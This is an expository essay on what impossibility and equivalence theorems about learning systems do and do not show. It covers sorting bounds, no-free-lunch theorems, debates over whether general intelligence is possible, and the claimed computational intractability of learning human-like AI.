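# What Impossibility and Equivalence Theorems About Learning Systems Do and Do Not Show

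## What a theorem about learning systems states, and what a broad conclusion adds

Learning systems are programs that work out how to behave from data instead of following rules that somebody wrote out in full. Some theorems about them are impossibility results, showing that no method of a stated kind meets a stated requirement. Others are equivalence results, showing that two descriptions or two classes of system agree in a stated respect, for instance that a neural network gives the same outputs as a model of a different type. The tradition goes back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no single program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

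Outside mathematics, people cite these theorems for much larger conclusions: that general intelligence is impossible, that nobody can align or contain an advanced AI system, or that trying to understand a neural network from the inside is hopeless. Here, "theorem" means the formal statement as proved, with all its assumptions, and a "reading" is a conclusion about real systems that someone draws from it. A reading nearly always depends on a bridge premise, an extra claim that the theorem does not prove. The premise may well be true, and there may be good evidence for it, but that evidence must come from outside the proof, and the reading is only as certain as the premise.

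### A limit on sorting

Sorting weights is a small but complete example from outside AI. Suppose someone has eight unlabelled weights, all different, and a balance scale that compares two at a time. How many weighings do they need to guarantee the correct order from lightest to heaviest?

Eight weights can stand in 8! = 40,320 different orders. Each weighing has two possible outcomes, so fifteen weighings can produce at most 2 to the power 15, or 32,768, different records of outcomes. That is fewer than 40,320. At least two orders must therefore lead to the same record, and a method that has only the record to go on will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them. So any method that sorts by comparing pairs needs at least 16 comparisons in the worst case for eight items. (Sixteen are in fact enough. For twelve items the same count gives 29, while the true minimum is 30,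 so an argument of this kind can understate the difficulty.)

The theorem covers the class of all methods that sort by comparing pairs of items, including those nobody has invented yet. Such results are strong because no future method in the class can beat the limit. The theorem does not cover methods that get information about the items in some other way.

The theorem's meaning also depends on its quantifiers, words such as "every", "some" and "most". For every method in the class, some starting order requires at least 16 comparisons. The hard order can differ from method to method. No order is hard for all of them, because a method that begins by checking for one particular order can confirm it with seven comparisons. "Every method fails somewhere" is a different claim from "there is a place where every method fails" and from "every method fails nearly everywhere", but a careless reader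 can easily confuse them.

A theorem also fixes the resources and the evidence. In this one, the resource is the number of comparisons, and their outcomes are the method's only information about the weights. Finally, a theorem fixes what counts as success, which here is the complete correct order every time. Finding only the heaviest weight takes just seven comparisons. If some mistakes are acceptable, fifteen comparisons may be enough, since the counting argument shows only that a fifteen-comparison method can get at most about 81 per cent of the possible orders right.

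If the items are eight different whole numbers between 1 and 20 instead of weights, a program can sort them with twenty counters. It goes through the list once, adding one to the counter that matches each number, and then reads off the counters from first to last. This method, called counting sort, never compares two items, so the bound does not apply to it. For a million different whole numbers below two million, counting sort takes a few million elementary steps, while any comparison method needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. However, counting sort needs a counter for every possible value, so it becomes impractical when the values run into the trillions.

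"Sorting cannot be faster than this" is thus a reading, and its bridge premise is that comparing pairs is the only way to learn about the items. This premise is true for the weights on the scale, so the reading is sound there, but it is false for small whole numbers. Checking the proof cannot show which case applies, because the theorem is the same in both.

### Undecidable, intractable, unidentifiable, equivalent

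A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input, even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example is Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. A program can still answer an undecidable question correctly for many inputs and return "don't know" for the rest.

Intractable problems are solvable in principle, but researchers believe that solving large instances takes more computing time than is feasible. They usually believe this about a problem because it has been proved NP-hard. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* explains the idea with a jigsaw puzzle. Finding the right arrangement of a large puzzle may take an unfeasibly long search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method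 for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which includes many practical problems. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size (polynomial time).

Most researchers think that no such method exists. This is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists among the field's open problems. An argument from NP-hardness therefore depends on an unproved, though very widely held, claim. Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that every algorithm for an NP-hard problem gives a wrong answer on some inputs, takes more than polynomial time on some inputs, or both (Tim Roughgarden, *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, 2020). It does not establish how many such inputs there are or whether they ever arise in practice.

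A quantity is unidentifiable when even unlimited data of the stated kind cannot single it out. More computing time does not help, because the limit is in the evidence. For example, if a rectangle is known only to have an area of 12, measuring the area again will never show whether the sides are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, but measuring one side will. A broad conclusion drawn from an unidentifiability theorem therefore needs the further premise that no other kind of evidence is available, and usually also that the difference between the candidate values matters for the purpose at hand.

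An equivalence result shows that two systems are the same in a stated respect, but they may differ in others. Two sorting programs, MergeSort and InsertionSort, are equivalent in their outputs because they return the same sorted list for every input. Roughgarden uses the pair to show how differently they behave otherwise. On a list of n items, MergeSort takes time proportional to n log n, whether or not the list is already in order. InsertionSort takes time proportional to n on a list that is already sorted, and to n² in general. Inferring from the equivalence that the two programs run equally fast, or work the same way inside, requires the further premise that programs with the same outputs also match in these respects, which is false for this pair.

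### The hardest case and the typical case

Sixteen comparisons is a worst-case figure, which measures a method's performance on the hardest instance, however rare. An average-case figure is the mean over instances under a stated probability distribution. The two can differ enormously, and much of the dispute over theorems about AI concerns this difference.

Roughgarden collects examples in which worst-case analysis is a poor guide to choosing an algorithm. The simplex method, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, routinely solves problems with millions of variables. Yet in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The ellipsoid method, the first alternative guaranteed to run in polynomial time on every input, is slower in practice. Clustering, the task of dividing data points into coherent groups,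 is NP-hard in almost all its natural formulations, but lightweight programs regularly find sensible groups in real data. One explanation may be that the hard instances look like random scatter, which people have no reason to cluster.

Machine learning itself belongs on the list. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Roughgarden recalls that researchers used to dismiss this type of problem as computationally intractable. Yet simple step-by-step methods often train networks quickly, and explaining why became a research topic.

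Worst-case theorems still matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* report a common observation that worst-case complexity is often the more reliable measure of how hard a problem is, unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. An average depends on the assumed distribution of inputs, and Roughgarden, in *Distributional Analysis* (2020), warns that designers can overfit a method to one such distribution. The average case can also be almost as hard as the worst case. For example, if all 40,320 orders of the eight weights are equally likely, a comparison method still needs at least 15.3 comparisons on average.

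Security is the other exception. Worst-case analysis in effect assumes that an opponent who knows the method chooses the input. Roughgarden finds this "rather paranoid" as a general model of data, but he exempts security applications, where such an opponent exists. A theorem that some input defeats every filter of a certain type may matter little for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but a lot for one whose users are searching for that input.

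### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Physicists call their impossibility results no-go theorems. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) examines what such theorems can and cannot imply for a research programme. Its main case is a result that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula published in 1967. Theorists had hoped to merge the symmetries of space and time with the "internal" symmetries that relate one type of particle to another. Coleman and Mandula proved that, under five explicit conditions, the two kinds can only exist side by side, without merging. On Dardashti's account, this result finally ended the effort.

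In the early 1970s, three groups with other aims combined the two kinds of symmetry in what physicists now call supersymmetry. None of their papers mentioned the theorem. They had used graded Lie algebras, a more general mathematical structure than the ordinary Lie algebras that Coleman and Mandula took for granted, and this assumption was not among the five on the list. The theorem is correct, but it covers a narrower class of systems than its readers supposed, much as with the weights and the whole numbers. Here, though, the readers were experts, and the omission took years to surface.

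Dardashti describes four ways to respond to a no-go theorem, only one of which is to abandon the goal. He also discusses John von Neumann's 1932 proof that hidden variables cannot complete quantum mechanics. In 1963 two physicists called it "rather decisive". Three years later John Bell wrote that the formal proof "does not justify his informal conclusion", and in 2010 the philosopher Jeff Bub argued that Bell had misconstrued von Neumann's claim. Dardashti notes that mathematicians seldom disagree like this about what a theorem implies. Theorems about learning systems are mathematics, but when someone applies them to machines that companies build and train, disagreements like those in physics seem more likely.

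### Theorems as advice on AI safety

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy, gathers impossibility theorems that bear on AI and offers them as guides and warnings for work on safety and policy. It sorts them by mechanism into deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that certain theorems are too specific, or have implicit assumptions that limit their application, and they conclude that the deductive results rule out guarantees of 100 per cent security. The broader conclusion that "AI cannot be made safe enough to use" needs a further premise about how much less than 100 per cent is acceptable. Engineers and regulators in other industries decide that without a theorem.

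*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Peter Eckersley, 2018) gives more specific advice. It starts from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live at different levels of welfare. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of five conditions, each of which looks hard to reject. One condition, roughly, is that a population in which everyone is equally well off is better than an equally large one in which everyone is worse off. The proof constructs a series of possible worlds in which the conditions require each world to be better than the next and the last to be better than the first, a cycle that no ranking can contain.

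Eckersley recommends that AI systems which make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective that ranks all outcomes in one complete order. They could instead have an uncertain objective, such as a set of complete rankings with a probability attached to each. He shows that the impossibility then becomes a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the cycle consists of n required comparisons, every complete ranking violates at least one of them. The probabilities of violating each comparison therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one comparison has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated.

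The recommendation is reasonable, but the theorems prove only part of what it needs. It assumes that the decisions of, say, a medical system include the kind of comparisons that generate the cycle, and a program that allocates beds among tonight's patients may never face one. It also assumes that violating a condition is worse than having an objective that leaves some choices open. Eckersley himself discusses five possible responses to the theorems, and a philosopher who is content to give up one of the conditions can keep a complete ranking. Eckersley offers two conjectures and no proof for the hoped-for link between uncertain objectives and fewer severe accidents. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further, using Eckersley's discussion and Arrhenius's theorem as part of a case about whether humans can control AI at all. That step needs another premise, for instance that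 control requires the controllers to have a consistent ranking of all populations, but people control many things without one.

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), a preprint, draws a far bolder conclusion. It concerns universal approximators, which are families of models flexible enough to approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The preprint claims to eliminate "entire classes" of alignment research, including interpretability and AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot the errors. Its whole argument against debate is that debate requires universal approximation for complex reasoning and therefore leads to catastrophe. That step is a doubtful bridge premise. Universal approximation is a property of a family of networks of unlimited size, whereas a trained debater is a single network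 that computes one function. The debater only has to handle the arguments that come up, which is much less demanding than approximating every continuous function.

At the other end of the range, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI, treats every impossibility result as a design specification. Its model is Arrow's theorem, which states that no voting rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of fairness and consistency conditions. Economists eventually stopped treating the result as a loss and began to study which condition to relax. The thesis concedes that a result whose only lesson is to avoid the problem would count against its principle, and it reports none in the four areas it covers. Counting sort fits the pattern, since it came from dropping the restriction to comparisons. But somebody has to be free to drop the condition,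 and the person with eight unlabelled weights and a balance scale can only make comparisons.

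## No-free-lunch theorems and the claim that general intelligence is impossible

In supervised learning, a program receives examples with the right answers attached and must predict the answers for new cases. A spam filter, for example, learns from messages that people have already sorted. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems about this task, and some people have since cited them as proof that general intelligence cannot exist.

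The simplest version assumes a finite number of possible cases, each with one of two labels. A labelling gives the correct label for every case. If all possible labellings count equally, every learner has an average error of one half on the cases it has not seen, the same as tossing a coin. The theorem covers every rule that turns data into predictions, however much computing time or memory the rule uses.

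The proof works by counting functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with more than two labels. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. A learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them send 0 to any given number in the range. If all the functions count equally, 0 is therefore no likelier to go to 0 than to 9, even though "every number goes to itself" looks like the obvious guess.

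### Three breakfasts

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use a smaller example that can be checked by hand. On each of three days, someone gets a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty (T) or not (N). Each morning a learner predicts which it will be, given only the results from earlier days. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A learner is defined by its predictions in seven situations (one on the first morning, two on the second, four on the third), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible learners.

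For any of these learners, each pattern of right and wrong guesses, such as right, wrong, right, occurs in exactly one history, because the learner's guess and its correctness together determine what the oatmeal was like each day. Of the eight patterns, one has no mistakes, three have one, three have two, and one has three. Every learner therefore has an error of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three, and 1 in one. The average is (0 + 1 + 2 + 1)/8 = 1/2.

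The table shows this for two learners. Both guess T on the first morning. After that, "Repeat" predicts the same as the day before and "Switch" predicts the opposite.

| History | Mistakes by Repeat | Mistakes by Switch |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Now suppose the cook tends to be consistent, so that TTT and NNN have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six histories 1/12 each. Repeat's expected error falls to 7/18, about 39 per cent, and Switch's rises to 11/18, about 61 per cent. If TNT and NTN are the likely histories instead, the two figures swap. All 128 learners tie only when the eight histories are equally likely. This is because two learners that differ in a single guess tie only if that guess has an even chance of being right, and if every guess has an even chance,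 all eight histories are equally likely.

### What the even weighting assumes

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the even weighting amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. If all eight histories are equally likely, then TTT and TTN are still equally likely after two tasty breakfasts. The same holds after any other start and for any number of days. They quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, which describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". All learners do equally badly in such a universe, but this implies little about how well they do in other universes.

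Wolpert knew this, and wrote that he was making no claim about how algorithms compare in the real world, only about what one can prove without assumptions about the problem. He also defended the even weighting as the average case, because for every weighting that favours one algorithm over another there is one that does the reverse. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this defence relies on averaging evenly over weightings, which needs as much justification as the original even weighting. They see no reason to think that learning problems follow any objective distribution, let alone an even one. This seems right, but it doesn't refute Wolpert's more modest point that logic alone cannot rule out a world without patterns.

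The theorem shows that no learner does much better than chance on most labellings, if every labelling counts equally. With 100 unseen yes-or-no cases, any given learner gets 70 or more right on only about one labelling in 25,000. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, dismisses such theorems as uninteresting because an intelligence only needs to do well in most environments, but the theorem rules that out too if "most" gives every environment equal weight. A better answer is that nearly all of those labellings have no pattern, and nobody has a reason to expect the world to produce all labellings with equal probability.

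A weaker statement holds without any weighting. For every learner that takes only data, there is some situation in which it does badly while another learner does well. The standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives a precise version. If a learner sees at most half of the possible cases, there is a task on which its expected error is above 1/4, although another learner would make no mistakes on it. As with the sorting methods, the learners do not all fail in the same situation. Repeat gets everything wrong in NTN, and Switch gets everything wrong in NNN. So every such learner has an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer some generalisations to others that fit the data equally well, and this bias suits some situations and not others.

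A bias is not a defect, and some methods can still be better than others even though all have one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that many standard methods take as input both the data and a model, which is a family of candidate rules that the user considers plausible. Learning theory can then show that a method does well relative to the model. For example, cross-validation tests each candidate on data held back from training and picks the one with the fewest errors, while "anti-cross-validation" picks the one with the most. The two are equally good under the even weighting, but learning theory supports cross-validation over anti-cross-validation when a model is given.

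### An argument against an intelligence explosion

The claim that general intelligence is impossible follows from the theorem only if "general" means successful on every logically possible problem, or if the problems an intelligence meets come in a roughly even mix.

In November 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library for neural networks, published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until AIs were far more intelligent than humans. The essay's original title called this impossible; the list of essays on Chollet's website now has "implausibility". One of his arguments was that general intelligence does not exist, and that the no-free-lunch theorem establishes this "for a fact", since no algorithm beats random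 chance across all possible problems. His wording is closer to a companion theorem about search and optimisation, which also averages evenly over all problems.

The following week, in a blog post titled *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and its use in the essay "not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticism in the essay, but nothing close to a proof of impossibility.

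Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main example is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. The formula follows from treating every bias as equally likely at the start. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads. This is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A predictor that instead starts by treating every sequence of flips as equally likely stays at 1/2, even after a thousand heads in a row.

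If a coin lands heads exactly 500 times in 1,000 flips, there is no bias to learn, and Laplace's rule gives the sequence that occurred a probability about 25 times smaller than the fifty-fifty predictor does. If all 1,000 flips land heads, the rule gives that sequence a probability of 1 in 1,001, while the fifty-fifty predictor gives it 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. There is still no free lunch, because each predictor has a total probability of 1 to spread over the same 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. Laplace's rule gives lopsided sequences more probability by giving somewhat less to the balanced ones, which are far more numerous. This makes it a much better choice than the fifty-fifty predictor in a world where coins are often biased.

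Yudkowsky uses Laplace's rule to show that generality comes in degrees. A predictor that always assigns heads a probability of 73 per cent is ideal for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule does about as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also handle a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. A person can do still more, such as noticing that HTTHTTHTT repeats every three flips, where Laplace's rule would settle on a probability of 1/3 for heads. This ranking assumes a world with patterns, and Yudkowsky accepts that humans would stop functioning in a universe whose future had no describable relation to its past. So he too makes an assumption about the world, but everybody already accepts his in practice, whereas hardly anyone believes in the even mix that Chollet's argument needs.

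None of this shows that an intelligence explosion is possible or likely, and Yudkowsky says he is not making that case. Chollet also argued that a human brain is specialised for a human body and would cope badly in an octopus's, and that intelligence depends on its surroundings, including human culture. Neither argument depends on the theorem. Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, agreed with parts of the essay but not with its title. He did not mention no-free-lunch results and discussed the pace of scientific progress, which seems the more useful subject to debate.

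### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. He said they are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis also remarked how amazing it is that humans invented chess, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

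The two did not disagree about how good AI systems were at the time. A few weeks later, both said that the language models of the day fell short of human-level intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis also conceded that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from.

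The theorem then appeared in a paper LeCun co-authored, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They examine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reject most of them. They argue that definitions covering everything computable are not feasible because no single algorithm works best for every problem. They then restate the argument in terms of energy, saying that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better.

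The energy argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem holds even for a learner with unlimited energy, because the learner's data do not determine the answers for unseen cases. The energy argument does not depend on unseen cases, and would apply even to a system that only had to look up correct answers it had already stored.

Part of the argument from finite resources holds without the theorem. Suppose each case has 30 yes-or-no features, which gives about a billion possible cases and 2 to the power of a billion ways to label them. A system with half a billion bits of memory can represent at most 2 to the power of half a billion of these labellings, a vanishingly small fraction. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar point about brains, and better learning methods will not remove this limit. But the limit concerns arbitrary labellings, and almost none of those are of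 interest to anyone.

Finite energy leads to specialisation only if each task requires its own share of the energy, and many tasks do not. Anyone who has learned long multiplication can solve an unlimited range of problems with one short procedure, and Laplace's rule adapts to every bias without storing a separate method for each. Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with biology, where a generalist organism never has the ideal traits for any one environment. This is a good reason to expect specialists to win particular contests, but a weaker reason to think that one system cannot be good at most of the things people do.

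The argument also doesn't apply to most of the definitions it is meant to rule out. The paper lists one that requires human-level or better performance on "a wide range of tasks", and calls it unrealisable with finite resources, although a wide range of tasks need not be infinite. It rejects Hassabis's own definition, roughly any cognitive task that humans can do, mainly because humans are not truly general, which is only an objection to the word "general". It proposes instead a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that fills in skills humans lack. Neither the theorem nor the energy argument gives any reason to think that this is easier to build than what other people call AGI.

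Hassabis's case has a similar weakness. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and it can carry out any computation that any program can. Hassabis argued that a general system can, "in the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models are approximately such machines. (Other theorems address whether the networks behind today's language models qualify.) But a Turing machine can compute a function only when it is given the right program, whereas learning means finding such a program from examples. Each labelling of the billion cases above is computable, since a program can store a billion answers in a table. Yet if the labelling has no pattern, a learner that has seen half the table still has to guess the other half, so "enough data" would have to include every case, leaving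 nothing to predict.

Unlimited data is not always enough either. Given any program that predicts the next item in a sequence of zeros and ones, a computer can generate a sequence by running the program and always choosing the opposite of its prediction. This sequence is computable, and the program gets every item wrong. So no program can learn to predict every computable sequence, however much time, memory and data it has. Ebtekar and colleagues use a version of this argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

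Hassabis's remaining claim is that people, and perhaps AI systems, can learn a very wide range of things from the amounts of data actually available. This is plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from experience with learning systems.

### The shared preference for simplicity

Some of that evidence dates from 2023, when Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson set out to explain why one type of network works on so many different problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, the version published in 2024, measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. At most about one string in 500,000 can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself, so weighting all possible datasets equally puts almost all the weight on patternless ones.

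Real datasets look quite different. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on standard image and tabular datasets, then used the trained networks to compress the labels. If the labels had no pattern, this would almost never save space, because the compressed file has to include the network itself. For most of the tabular datasets, the compressed file was much smaller than the uncompressed labels. They also took data with no visual content, such as records of clicks and airline delays, and trained networks designed for vision on it by arranging each record as a small picture. The networks still learned to classify unseen records well, and a bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their success.

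Language models also assign higher probability to simpler sequences. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave them. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence grew longer, and larger versions gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. To see how much of this comes from training, they also generated ten-digit binary strings with untrained copies of the older GPT-2, whose internal numbers were still random. Even these copies produced repetitive strings far more often than they would if every string were equally likely.

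These models are several generations old, and ten-symbol strings are very different from scientific reasoning. The results still help explain the historical shift from specialised methods for each task to the same few network designs. They also bear on another common reading of the theorems, that a human expert has to choose the right learner for every problem. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that with 20,000 held-back examples, a program can choose among 100 million candidate models by cross-validation, and the chosen model's error on those examples will, with 99 per cent probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on new ones. This is consistent with the theorem because the guarantee is only that the estimate is close, and the error itself may still be high. In a patternless world, the program would correctly estimate that every candidate does about as well as guessing at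 random.

Goldblum and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions of inductive bias. The theorems show why a learner needs a bias at all. The untrained GPT-2, for example, has one before it sees any data.

In their September 2026 paper, Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience alone cannot justify expecting simplicity to keep working. They apply the counting argument to whole problems instead of single cases. However many problems a learner has solved, the next one could still be any function at all, and if every function counts equally, there is no reason to expect it to resemble the others. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature carries a fixed rule from numbers to numbers, and every day the creatures that give the wrong answer to that day's input die. If the original population contains all possible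 rules in equal numbers, the creatures that have survived three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Evolution can produce good learners only if the starting population already contains more of some rules than others. Ebtekar and colleagues think it did, because molecules fall into simple arrangements more often than complicated ones.

Their own answer builds on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that blends the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight. If a program has a weight of one in a thousand, the blend gives any sequence at least a thousandth of the probability that the program gives it. The blend can therefore never do much worse than a program with a reasonable weight. But which programs are short depends on the programming language, so a critic can always question the choice of language. Ebtekar and colleagues reply by measuring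 length from an "information vantage point", which includes everything the learner can already look up. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but somebody with an internet connection can fetch it with a short command. They prove that another predictor can beat this version of the method by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that the learner could not have obtained.

This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, but it changes what counts as success. The method is guaranteed to predict almost as well as any realistic rival, even though its predictions may be inaccurate. It is less clear whether it explains today's AI systems. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because of the halting problem, and Ebtekar and colleagues describe as preliminary the evidence that current systems approximate it. Their guarantee also assumes unlimited computing time, whereas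 real learners have to find patterns in a feasible number of steps. No-free-lunch theorems ignore computing time, so they cannot show whether real learners can do this.

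## The argument that learning human-like AI from data is computationally intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that anyone who tries to build human-like AI by machine learning will run out of time before finding the pattern in the data, even with all the data they need. Its central result, the Ingenia theorem, is about computing time and, unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, assumes that there is a pattern to find.

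### Dr. Ingenia's task

The theorem takes its name from a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors and come from the true distribution of human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The paper also assumes that human thinking is a form of computation, so there is at least one program that behaves like a human. Dr. Ingenia has to find such a program, or one that comes close.

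The formal version of this task is called AI-by-Learning. Situations are strings of n bits, and in each situation some of the possible behaviours count as human-like. Dr. Ingenia receives a way of sampling examples and a number K, and must produce a program at most K bits long. When a situation s comes up at random, the program has to choose a human-like behaviour with a probability of at least

|B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

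Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |B_s| is the number that are human-like in situation s, so the fraction is the success rate of a random guess. The extra term ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like and n is 100, an ε of 1/n² raises the required success rate from 1 per cent to only 1.01 per cent. Dr. Ingenia needs only a similarly small probability of finding a program that meets this requirement.

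### The problem behind the proof

The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, each example is a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether a fast program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or whether no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, however long it runs. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

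Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method. Someone could use it to find out whether a perfect program exists by giving it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, setting K equal to k, running it many times and testing each resulting program on fresh examples. If a perfect program exists, at least one run will very probably produce a program that clearly beats chance. Otherwise none will, because no program that short can clearly beat chance.

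Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, had already proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. His proof uses randomised reductions, so concluding that no fast method exists requires an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP, namely that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm, even one that uses randomness and occasionally makes a mistake. Most researchers believe this as well.

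The hardness result depends on the limit on the program's length. In Hirahara's construction, the perfect program, if there is one, computes a linear function, meaning it adds up certain bits of the string and outputs whether the total is odd or even. Hirahara notes that standard algebra quickly finds a function that fits the data, and that the hard part is deciding whether a small program can compute it. Writing out such a function in full takes only about n bits, one for each position in the string, so in the hard cases the program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation.

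An engineer with a little more memory could learn to predict these labels almost perfectly. Van Rooij and colleagues treat K as the available memory and allow Dr. Ingenia to buy more, which would make these cases easy. Today's language models take up far more memory than the prompts they receive, so the proof does not show that their developers face a hard problem, even if the behaviour to be learned is arbitrary. A different proof might show this. Learning is also hard without a tight length limit if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, although nobody has proved that it is NP-hard.

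### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They accept that very simple situations may be manageable, but expect the time and data needed to become astronomical at the complexity of real life. They therefore consider any system engineers build within the next few decades a "decoy" at best. They argue that it may look human in casual tests, but will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", and that stricter tests will reveal the errors.

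They apply the same conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each has to cope with an unlimited variety of situations. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help. If building each piece were tractable, putting the pieces together would have to be intractable, because otherwise building the whole would be tractable.

The paper argues against claims that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and near, and against using AI systems as models of the human mind. It does not deny that the mind is computational. It recommends that cognitive scientists use computation to state theories precisely and work out their consequences, without trying to rebuild the mind.

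Public accounts of the theorem differ in how strong they make its conclusion. The Dutch IT magazine Computable reported that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AGI by machine learning, and quoted van Rooij as calling it impossible. Neerlandistiek (2024), a website about Dutch language and literature, reported a more careful version from a talk, that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This leaves open whether some reasonable assumption would make the problem easier.

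### Human behaviour or any behaviour

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof uses the symbol D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour when AI-by-Learning is introduced, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. The labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance therefore need not have anything to do with people, and a method that learns human behaviour could fail on them without contradiction.

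Human behaviour has a lot of structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. Guerzhoy gives the example of chess, where any model of human moves can take the rules of the game for granted. He accepts that the proof can go through if AI-by-Learning covers every distribution of the permitted kind, but then the task is learning in general, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn. If the task is to learn human behaviour, the proof is missing a step showing that the problem is still hard for distributions with that structure.

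Guerzhoy supports this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. A defender could reply that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas intractability concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. Guerzhoy's other example is harder to dismiss because it covers images of any size. The task is to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. A program can average the pixels and find the dividing line from examples, but with the same substitution, the proof would show that this task is intractable too.

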